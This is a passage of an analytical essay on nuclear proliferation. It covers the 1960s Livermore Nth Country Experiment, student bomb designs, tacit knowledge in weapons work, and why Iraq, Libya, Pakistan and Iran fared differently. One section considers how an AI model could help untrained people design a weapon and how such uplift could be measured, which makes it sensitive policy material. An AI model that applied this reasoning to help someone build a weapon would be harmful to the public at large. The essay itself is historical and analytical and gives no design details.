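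David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in the spring of 1964, each working half time. Robert Selden joined them full time a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had received their doctorates in 1964. Dobson had studied radioactive decay and the magnetism of atomic nuclei, Pipkorn solid-state physics, and Selden liquid helium. None had trained in the specialities that weapons designers use. Dobson's doctorate was in nuclear physics, however, so *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) goes too far in describing them as having "no nuclear knowledge".

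Under the Atomic Energy Act, anything the physicists invented would be secret at once, so they needed security clearances and had to work inside the laboratory, among people who already knew the answers. To prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", the laboratory let them communicate with the committee overseeing the experiment only in writing. They could ask support staff to run calculations and experiments, as long as the work relied on open information and techniques. The staff sent back the results of calculations but not the computer programs, and never volunteered information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, asked by a tourist whether a road goes to Boston, answers "yes" without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

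The physicists therefore had to work out for themselves what they needed to know. Dobson and Selden said that finding the right questions had seemed a major part of the problem. Their isolation may not have been perfect. According to the National Security Archive, the records include a discussion of possible security leaks that the physicists noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature, but censors have removed the details.

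The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after more than two and a half years. "It was incredible how we kept underestimating the time," Selden said at the briefings. But they worked part-time for much of that period, and the total effort was about three person-years. Almost half of that was spent on the final report and other paperwork, and the design itself took a little over one and a half person-years.

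### Whether the design would have worked

In April 1967 the laboratory told the physicists to assume that their device had been tested, and gave them results. No explosion took place. The committee then held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", to mark the arrival of a sixth nuclear power. (China had become the fifth in 1964.)

Censors removed most of the laboratory's technical assessment of the design. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, examined what remained of the summary report and found little support for the popular story. Two reviewers at the laboratory had written that its own calculations, made with programs the physicists could not use, disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Nothing in the surviving text suggested that anyone except the physicists expected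 the design to work as planned. Wellerstein concluded that people should not cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

The best evidence on the other side was then Dobson's memory. Decades later he told the Guardian that Frank had taken the two physicists aside after their last presentation and said the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein points out that "the same order of magnitude" could mean one kiloton or ten, and his own hunch was a few kilotons at most. Dobson's story also does not fit easily with the 1969 report, in which the physicists already have their test results in April 1967, before the briefings began.

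The records from 2025 strengthen the case that the design was a success. Frank said at the briefings that the experiment had used only open sources and had succeeded, and that both facts were unclassified. A State Department announcement of one briefing said that the physicists had "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design". The announcement adds little to Frank's statement, because the official who wrote it had learned about the experiment from an earlier briefing. Neither document gives the standard for success. But the audiences included the CIA and the weapons designers at Los Alamos, and it is hard to see why Frank would have told them the experiment had succeeded if his own laboratory thought the design would not work.

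The reviewers' criticism and Frank's verdict can both be right, since a device can explode powerfully and still fall far from its designers' prediction. The physicists probably produced a design that experts expected to explode, but could not reliably predict how well it would perform. Unlike the physicists, a terrorist group would have no laboratory experts to tell it how its design would perform.

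### What the result says about secrecy

If that reading is correct, secrecy about basic design was a weak barrier by 1967. The physicists said they had two advantages over the far more distinguished scientists of wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of postwar literature. Burr quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, making the first point in 1945 when he said the big secret was "that the thing went off". No government could remove either advantage, and the open literature has grown for another sixty years.

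The history of state weapons programs supports the same conclusion. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that access to written information usually explains neither the successes nor the failures of countries that sought the bomb. Even the Soviet Union, which had detailed reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs, used them to check and coordinate its own research rather than as a blueprint. Wellerstein still sees a modest case for secrecy, because it may delay a country's program and make it more expensive, which gives diplomats longer to work.

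The experiment is also evidence against a strong version of the view that weapons knowledge passes only from person to person. Dobson and Selden had no working contact with weapons designers, who were under orders not to teach them anything, yet they produced a design that the laboratory called successful. But this evidence covers only work on paper. Whenever the physicists needed an experiment, skilled staff at one of the world's best-equipped laboratories did it for them, so the exercise cannot show how much hands-on skill a builder would need.

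The experiment is even weaker evidence about whether a group could build a weapon. Livermore left out the problem of getting the material, which its own cost study identified as the major expense. The study estimated that the plants to make it would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The physicists' report apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to work from, but no shop ever tried. Designs that look sound to experts can also fail, and the first devices by Livermore's professional designers fizzled when tested in the 1950s.

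The participants were also unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. He said the laboratory chose its researchers strictly, and these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. That is still a lot of people, and most states could find a few of similar ability. A terrorist group would find this much harder, because its physicists must also be willing to join. Selden, who went on to work in weapons development, later said that a terrorist group could certainly make a nuclear weapon if its members were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

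Wellerstein raises a different difficulty with applying the result to terrorism. The physicists were working for an imaginary government and chose a harder problem than they had to, partly because it was more interesting. The laboratory's reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results. A terrorist group could settle for a cruder weapon, so the experiment may overstate how much design work the group would face. However, its choice of participants and facilities understates how hard the group would find that work.

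### The student designs

Several students produced their own bomb designs in the 1970s, when the public knew nothing of the Livermore work. GBH's television documentary *The Plutonium Connection* (1975) investigated how easily someone could design a bomb from unclassified information, and its producer, John Angier, used a 20-year-old student's work to illustrate this. The following year John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a bomb design as a term paper for an arms control seminar taught partly by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

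Phillips needed a good mark and got an A. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, he found nearly everything in public sources and guessed at one part. The press made him famous as the "A-Bomb Kid", and the French and the Pakistanis asked for copies, which he politely refused. In Time's version, Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him.

These designs are much weaker evidence than Livermore's. Phillips's A in a seminar didn't show that his design would work, and people at Princeton argued for months about whether it would. Critics of Phillips and of Dimitri Rotow, another student designer, objected that a designer without test data has little reason for confidence, which is also Wellerstein's objection to the Livermore physicists. The students did show that a motivated undergraduate could collect a good deal of relevant material without help from a weapons laboratory.

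According to Time, all of Phillips's sources were public, but the paper that brought them together became a top-secret document. The Energy Department has likewise withheld the whole bibliography of the Livermore experiment, although every publication in it was public. Officials evidently think it is worth protecting the knowledge of which publications matter and how they fit together, even when anyone can read the publications themselves.

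### The same exercise with an AI model

AI models are good at selecting and connecting published work, so a model could add something even when the information is already open. Safeguards aside, it could find the relevant literature, explain it, do many of the calculations and suggest what to ask next. It could also tell users when they were on the wrong track. The experiment's rules denied the Livermore physicists this kind of help, and they found its absence a large part of the difficulty.

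How much the help matters depends on who gets it. It would have saved Dobson and Selden some months, perhaps most of the year and a half. A state that needs years to build plants for its material would hardly notice it. A group with stolen material and one competent physicist might gain more, because it would need to recruit fewer specialists, each of whom could betray it. Wellerstein doubted the Livermore design partly because three new physicists had too narrow a range of skills, and thought more experienced people with some engineering and chemistry might have done better. An AI model has that wider range of skills, at least in theory.

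A model would be less able to give a user confidence in the result. Wellerstein attributes American and Soviet confidence in their weapons to thousands of test explosions, which the designers used to correct their equations. Much of the test data is secret, so a model trained on public text would lack it. The model could check a design for mistakes, but a user who knew no physics could not independently judge whether the check was right.

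Repeating the exercise with untrained people and an AI model would therefore test something different. Livermore used people with excellent training but gave them no access to secrets. The new version would also withhold secrets, but it would use people without the training and test whether a model could replace that training. Livermore needed only one team, because one success shows that something is possible. To measure uplift, researchers would need several teams with the model and several without it, and preferably some trained physicists for comparison. Many current tests only put questions to a model and make no such comparison.

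If the untrained teams with a model succeeded and those without it failed, the result would undermine the claim that a group needs physicists to design a weapon. It would not show whether the group could get the material or build anything with it. The public might not learn the result, because only people with weapons experience could judge the designs, and under American law the designs would be secret as soon as the teams produced them.

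## Hands-on skill in the weapons laboratories

The Livermore physicists had skilled staff to run their experiments, so their design did not show how much practical skill a bomb takes. The best-known case that it takes a great deal is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). They argued that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together, and that if design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". The physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it.

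Their main subject was disarmament, not terrorism. But if a state with complete written records would struggle to rebuild the bomb, a terrorist group with stolen material and a good library might be further from building one than people who see material as the main obstacle suppose.

### From Polanyi to the bomb

Michael Polanyi had a political reason for stressing tacit knowledge. According to Dennis, Polanyi feared for the freedom of science under Hitler and Stalin, and in Britain, where followers of the scientist J. D. Bernal wanted the state to plan research. If the essential part of scientific knowledge is personal, no government can possess it, and only working scientists can sensibly run science. Scholars have since used the idea to study nuclear weapons, which only governments have built.

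Later sociologists, above all Harry Collins, used the idea of tacit knowledge to explain why scientists often cannot repeat an experiment from its published description. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley invented it and published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

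A skill that exists only in people can disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi make this argument in full in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, where they compare weapons design to making stone tools. Some archaeologists believe they have relearned how to make such tools, but they had to work it out afresh and can't be sure they do it as their ancestors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that weapons designers' skill might vanish in the same way after two generations without weapons work.

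They relied on the history of wartime Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, and the experience of countries that built the bomb later. The interviews covered how designers work and left out anything classified.

### What the designers said

In 1942 many physicists expected the weapon to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, saying that once there was enough plutonium the rest would be "easy and obvious". The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much came from engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

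This history shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit. The physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had in their textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt this, but they admit that historians of Los Alamos had not been looking for the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge.

In interviews, American designers said that their programs left out important physics, even though by the late 1980s they had some of the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 percent of it. Designers needed judgement to know when to trust the program, and they took years to develop it. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to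 become a fully trained designer. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Another interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

The factories depended on tacit knowledge too. Written specifications were never complete, and production workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the plant asked the laboratory whether it mattered. Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

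Many of the designers had a motive for stressing judgement. They opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and saying that no computer could replace people with test experience helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

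That is a good answer to the suspicion of bias, but the interviews are also less relevant to basic weapons. Nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons, for which small errors matter most. One source told the sociologists that much of the physics is "quite forgiving" in bulkier, more basic ones. The Livermore experiment suggests the same, since physicists new to the field produced a credible design with about a year and a half of work. The ten-year figure is best read as the time it takes to train someone to design advanced weapons, and designing a basic one might take much less training.

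### Countries that tried to copy

The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected do not show that countries with written instructions built a bomb much faster than the Americans did. If the instructions were enough, those countries should have been much faster.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Written help with the design | Experienced designers to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None | None |
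| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed description from a spy | None |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Manual compiled from memory | Its own Los Alamos veterans |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Papers left by Soviet advisers | Soviet advisers, who said little |

The Soviet team had plenty of documents. *Notes on Dark Sun*, which covers Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a physicist who joined the Soviet atomic espionage department after the war and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes. The most valuable material included Klaus Fuchs's description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, decided that copying that bomb would be safer than relying on a Soviet design. He later said that his scientists and engineers still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". Officials asked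 why Khariton needed as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Engineering gave the team more trouble than physics, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer took charge of it.

Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. They hoped to build a copy of the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work", but found that knowing what a finished component should be like did not tell them how to make it, and that some parts of the work were new to all of them. A 1944 plan had envisaged a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon alone. The British also deliberately departed from the American design because they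 did not want a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon.

China got less help from its advisers. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, the designers left behind shredded papers that the Chinese managed to read.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that each country reinvented the bomb more than it copied it. The British case doesn't fit this well. If people carry the crucial knowledge, Britain should have finished sooner than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, but it took a year longer. This was partly because Stalin gave his programme top priority, while other British government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. But if a programme's length depends so heavily on its resources, it is a poor measure of tacit knowledge.

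These countries also had to produce their own fissile material while they worked on the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start, which is the relevant figure for a group with stolen material.

Livermore is the one case without this problem, because it could use the American stock of material. When the laboratory opened in 1952, few of its staff had designed a weapon, but those with the right clearances could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed, and one explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device stayed up. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, and it had no successful test until March 1955.

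Dennis takes this as evidence that well-trained people with full access to written knowledge can still fail if they lack experience. It does support that conclusion, but Livermore had decided not to copy Los Alamos and was trying new materials and methods, so people with more experience might have failed too. Overseas programmes had no other programme's full archive to read, yet their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their thesis.

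### Whether a weapons state can forget

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and when it set out to refurbish the warheads on its submarine missiles, it no longer knew how to make a classified material called Fogbank. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes a 2009 government audit, which found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that "almost all staff with expertise on production had retired or left". The problem delayed the refurbishment by more than a year.

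This is the standard example of uninvention, but the records were missing as well as the people, so it does not show the effect of losing skilled people alone. The Government Accountability Office's audit, *Nuclear Weapons*, also blamed management, because the agency had recognised the risk and drawn up a plan to deal with it but failed to carry it out.

Laura McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) is the best check on the larger prediction. McNamara, an anthropologist, spent six years observing Los Alamos from the inside, starting in 1997. Weapons staff joked that they were dinosaurs, and a senior engineer, worried that younger colleagues could not carry out a test if asked, wanted to know how anthropologists "save a dying culture". Almost fifteen years after testing ended, many of the most experienced designers had left, but McNamara found the American weapons programmes "remarkably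 healthy". The laboratories were even preparing to certify a new warhead without testing it.

McNamara thinks that MacKenzie and Spinardi defined tacit knowledge too narrowly, as technical skill that individuals possess and take with them when they retire. In her account, a community keeps its skills alive because its members share an identity and believe that their work matters, and the community in the weapons laboratories was developing new methods to replace the old ones. It also had several billion dollars a year to do so. Fifteen years is well short of two generations, so the original prediction could still come true for a country that really stopped its weapons work. But McNamara's revision makes the organisation more important than any particular expert, and a terrorist group would find that kind of organisation the hardest thing to assemble. Recruiting one retired designer would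 bring it some skill, but not the colleagues who used to check that designer's judgement.

Even complete disarmament would probably not make the loss of tacit knowledge permanent. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, thinks that a disarmed state could probably rebuild its weapons if it were willing to ignore time, difficulty and cost. Losing tacit knowledge would increase all three. Dennis's view that missing skill slows a programme without stopping it fits this evidence better than the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. He values the delay because it gives governments time to respond with diplomacy or economic pressure. MacKenzie and Spinardi end up close to his position when they compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction.

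### What changes for a group

*Nuclear terrorism's fatal assumptions* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2007) applies the argument to terrorists. It criticises the common belief that a group with the material would be only a few steps from a bomb, and cites the Soviet and British difficulties as evidence that know-how is a separate barrier. It also gives an example from biological weapons, a new Soviet anthrax plant in the 1980s that received about 400 pages of protocols and 65 senior specialists from other sites but still needed about five years to produce a usable weapon.

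Bunn and Wier's objection that such comparisons hold terrorists to a military standard applies here, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede much of it. Every well-documented programme after 1945 treated its first bomb as a step towards an arsenal. The material had cost so much that no government had a reason to save money on the design. The Soviet Union and Britain both chose to copy the more demanding of the two American wartime designs. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, the two sociologists wrote that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device made fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent, although American intelligence followed its programme in reasonable detail.

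Former weapons designers disagreed about how far such short cuts could go. Theodore Taylor, who had worked at Los Alamos, argued in the 1970s that a group with the material could make a crude bomb with ordinary tools. Teller dismissed the garage-built bomb as a myth. Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis, which concluded that terrorists could build a weapon, but only with the direct participation of people who knew several distinct technical fields. He and his co-authors accepted that published sources describe many of the necessary procedures, but thought the work was unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had done it before. MacKenzie and Spinardi preferred the later analysis, but said that nobody could be certain without direct evidence.

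Lower standards reduce the skill required. A group does not need the judgement that goes into designing a compact warhead, or a production line that makes weapons of consistent quality. It would still need people who could handle unfamiliar and dangerous materials competently. States also acquired their skill by making mistakes, and they could recover from those mistakes because their factories kept producing material and their staff did not face arrest. The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore weak as an estimate of how good a group's experts must be, but stronger as a reason to expect a group without experienced people to fail at its first attempt.

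People can gain some of this experience outside the weapons laboratories. According to Dennis, many American physicists of the 1930s had learned practical electronics from amateur radio and took that skill to the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that people now learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power and conventional military engineering. A group could in principle recruit from a much larger pool than former weapons designers, though each recruit would have to be willing and able to keep a secret.

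### Which skills machines could take over

Dennis illustrates deskilling with PCR, a DNA-copying method that was once a craft and is now a product. Building particle accelerators was also a craft, and today a company can buy one.

Some weapons work has already changed in this way. At wartime Los Alamos, a group of mostly scientists' wives spent weeks on the arithmetic for a single mathematical model, using hand-operated calculators. MacKenzie and Spinardi observed that by the mid-1990s it was easy and cheap to buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Specialised equipment that the first programmes had to invent was also on sale, although buying it was likely to attract attention. They thought skill was still needed despite such purchases, and cited Iraq, which had bought widely but was still short of skilled people.

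The need for hands-on skill has fallen faster in biology than in weapons work. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded the need for tacit knowledge in biology, and Nature, in an editorial on their paper, contrasted this with the supposed uninvention of the bomb. Demand probably explains part of the difference. Thousands of laboratories wanted to copy DNA, so a manufacturer could make money by selling a machine that simplified the job, and customers could quickly tell whether it worked. Bomb-making has no such market, and the few people who do the work keep what they learn secret. Deskilling is therefore more likely to reach weapons indirectly, through ordinary machining, chemistry and electronics, which have many customers.

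How much AI could add depends on why a piece of knowledge is tacit. Collins, whose classification Ritchie cites, distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has recorded it or because its owners withhold it. An AI model could fill many such gaps by drawing on related trades, except where the information is secret and nothing similar is public. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as a steady hand. A model can coach someone through a task, but only practice or an automated machine can supply the skill itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that computer-controlled machine tools had reduced but not ended the dependence on skilled machinists. Collective knowledge comes from belonging to a community with shared standards, like the senior designers who reviewed each other's proposals. A model might imitate that review,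 but it would need to have learned from similar decisions and their results.

In the 1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to artificial intelligence. This was a reasonable view of programs that followed written rules. Current models learn from examples, so a machine can acquire a skill that nobody has put into words, given a large enough record of people exercising it. Such records are plentiful for common industrial work but mostly secret for nuclear weapons, so the existing weapons laboratories have a better chance than any outsider of automating their designers' judgement.

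AI also narrows the difference between reading a document and asking an experienced colleague, on which the whole argument rests. A novice can describe a problem to a model, or show it a picture, and get a correction, which the Soviet engineers could not get from Fuchs's papers. Trials of AI in practical laboratory work can measure how much such corrections help, but results from biology would apply only partly to nuclear weapons work, because a beginner who gets bad advice about PCR can try again the next day with fresh supplies, whereas fissile material is hard to replace.

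## Late starters: Iraq, Libya, Pakistan and Iran

By the 1970s a government that wanted nuclear weapons could read a large open literature, buy precision machinery abroad and send its students to foreign universities. The Soviet and British teams of the 1940s had much less of this help, yet they built a bomb faster than almost every country that started later. Iraq and Libya had oil money and foreign suppliers but never built a weapon. Pakistan built one after a long effort. Iran, which says its programme is peaceful, had a large enrichment industry but no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025. All four had a government's budget and some outside knowledge, so something else must explain their different results.

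### The slowdown after 1970

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects that began after 1970 failed for good, and that the successful ones mostly took far longer than expected. According to *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews with a reply from Hymans, all seven states that tried between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Only three of the ten that had tried since 1970 succeeded, in seventeen years on average. Many specialists had expected later programmes to be quicker. In a 2009 history of the bomb, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman wrote that a well-industrialised country with enough talent, money and determination could have one in under three years.

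Hymans blames the slowdown mainly on management. In his account, scientists and engineers do good work when they have enough resources, control how they do it and care about the result, usually out of national pride. He calls providing these conditions respect for professional autonomy. States with settled rules and a professional civil service tend to provide them, but "neo-patrimonial" states, where power is personal and the ruler can interfere at will, tend not to. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that most attempts to build nuclear weapons since about 1970 had come from neo-patrimonial states. He thought this explained more of the slowdown than export controls and inspections did, though he accepted that those had helped in recent years.

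Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, listed the ten states that scored low on the index of government capacity that Hymans used as a rough measure. The table sorts all seventeen programmes by whether the state is on that list.

| Government capacity | Got the bomb | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | China, India, Pakistan, North Korea | Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia | Iran |
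| Not on the low list | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Israel, South Africa | South Korea | None |

Leaving out Iran, four of the nine low-capacity states succeeded, compared with six of the other seven states. That fits Hymans's theory. But China and India, the only low-capacity states that started before 1970, both succeeded, while only two of the seven that started later did, so weak institutions can't explain the whole slowdown. Something else probably made later programmes harder, and the obvious candidates are inspections, export controls and the threat of military attack. The numbers are small, and specialists disagree about how to sort the countries. Hymans counts India as well institutionalised, while Fuhrmann regards the Soviet Union as neo-patrimonial even though its programme was the second most efficient in history. Swapping those two countries between the groups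 leaves the totals unchanged.

Hymans replies that institutions do not fully determine whether a programme succeeds. He attributes China's success to a capable manager, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the scientists from Mao's interference, and to a more orderly faction of the leadership that was sometimes in control. This may well be right about China, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a historian can probably find someone who protected the scientists whenever a programme succeeds under a capricious ruler.

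### Iraq's scientists and their managers

In June 1981 Israel destroyed a research reactor complex in Iraq, which made Saddam Hussein more determined to get nuclear weapons. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes what followed, drawing on archives and interviews with participants. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they made the mistake of blaming another agency, which was run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the weapons programme.

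Saddam had created a bloated government of competing agencies, which helped keep him in power but made it hard for him to find out what any of them was doing. Inside the nuclear programme, scientists spent days in meetings blaming each other for delays, and joked that they were working on "unclear physics". Fear did not do much to reduce the delays. Kamil was notoriously brutal to his employees and threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose, but he never carried out the threat.

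Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame management, but they disagree about what was wrong with it. Hymans blames interference, which he says became "utterly asphyxiating" once Kamil took over. Braut-Hegghammer writes that the scientists mostly managed themselves, that nobody could check on them, and that the programme was beginning to make progress after the reorganisation. Kamil also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere.

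The years before Kamil are evidence against Hymans's argument. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer of the book, pointed out that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blamed their chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who compartmentalised information, discouraged the teams from talking to each other and insisted on an unproven approach to enrichment when a proven one existed. Iraq was also short of technical staff and industry. Kampani asked why the same government managed to build missiles and chemical and biological weapons if its way of ruling made complex projects impossible. The most likely answer is that those projects were easier than the nuclear programme and so less vulnerable to poor management.

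Kampani argues more generally that political leaders lack the knowledge to judge their own experts. Universities and ordinary research agencies have reviewers who can spot bad work, but a secret weapons programme operates outside them. Autonomy is therefore useful only if someone competent checks the results. Iraq's scientists had considerable autonomy for six years but no effective review.

Specialists also disagree about how close Iraq came. Kampani takes the evidence in Hymans's book to mean that Saddam was nowhere near a bomb before 1991. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had one by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and brought on the Gulf War. Dennis thinks Iraq might have built one eventually, but could never have made many with the enrichment method it was using. These views are compatible if bad management had left Iraq still several years from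 a bomb in 1990 and the war then stopped its program.

### What Pakistan brought from abroad

Pakistan also started without the necessary expertise or technology. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it set up a procurement network and sent agents to its embassies to obtain both. It also benefited from the work of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch laboratory that was a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning gas centrifuges. In 1974 he got access to classified centrifuge designs. He also learned from the scientists who had pioneered the technology, and so acquired some of the knowledge that documents leave out.

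Pakistan seems to have received even more help with the weapon itself. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China gave it blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two. If the reports are accurate, Pakistan was for a time in much the same position as a hypothetical terrorist group with stolen material, except that it also had a proven design and a government's resources. Dennis concludes that the gift had "minimal effect" on the programme's speed, because Pakistanis still had to learn for themselves how to build what the blueprints described.

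This would be some of the best evidence in the debate that skill is a separate obstacle, but the reports may be wrong. Even if they are right, Pakistan wanted an arsenal, which two bombs' worth of uranium could not supply. It would have continued with its own enrichment plant and engineering whether or not it could have assembled a Chinese bomb quickly. Its unchanged schedule therefore does not show how long a government in a hurry would have needed, and a terrorist group might want only one bomb.

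Khan's contribution to enrichment is clearer, though nobody can say how many years it saved. Pakistan still needed a long effort, and it succeeded despite being on the list of states with low government capacity. Unlike Iraq, it had a senior figure in its enrichment programme who had seen the technology working elsewhere and could presumably judge whether his staff were on the right track.

### Libya and the Khan network

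*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) calls Khan the father of Pakistan's centrifuge programme. He later sold nuclear technology to Libya, which had plenty of money but very few people who could use it.

Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, an extract from an article by Braut-Hegghammer, contrasts him with Saddam, who fragmented the Iraqi state but kept its parts running. Libya could not educate enough scientists and engineers, so it hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian. Some of the Egyptians went on strike in 1977, during a conflict between Egypt and Libya, and apparently won better conditions. Libyan scientists often didn't come to work, and the regime couldn't easily dismiss them because it had so few people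 to replace them.

The Libyan government spent enormous sums on equipment. Some of it broke, and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other items in their packaging because they feared the unstable electricity supply would ruin them. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor. Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s but, according to Braut-Hegghammer, had "zero results".

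The Khan network offered a way around these difficulties. It sold Libya equipment and documents, and Khan apparently promised a complete, ready-to-run system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Gaddafi had already bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Libya would also have depended on its supplier for every skill involved, and the supplier could have sold it defective equipment without Libya noticing.

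Libya gave up the programme in late 2003, and as far as Dennis can tell the promised complex never existed, so nobody knows whether well-paid foreign specialists living in Libya could have made the programme work. But Libya had been trying for three decades by then. It had more money than any terrorist group, territory that no police force could raid and an experienced supplier, and it never got close. Documents and equipment were not enough for Libya.

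### Kemp's small teams

Libya's enrichment programme failed, but Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge from the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled equipment. Kemp, who teaches nuclear engineering at MIT and once advised the US State Department, drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, gives the number of programmes as 21 and says his research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

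According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, at a level that many or most developing countries today could perhaps reach. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* (Jenkins) reports that 13 of the 20 states in the study had no outside help. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison between an early American effort, which used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, and a small centrifuge plant, which needs few staff and relatively little money. Kemp thinks the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary industry had caught up with machines that were once advanced.

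If this is right, the share of the Manhattan Project's budget spent on producing material is a poor guide to what a state would need today. Kemp also says that centrifuges make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect, whereas Allison and Herzog think outsiders can usually observe the production of material. Most of the countries in Kemp's cases managed without an experienced teacher, which weakens the idea that each newcomer needs one.

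American officials were less worried in 1960. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* includes an official estimate that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years and a more advanced country's help to build a centrifuge plant. Kemp argues that this gap in ability has since closed, because developing countries have become more capable while the technology has stayed the same.

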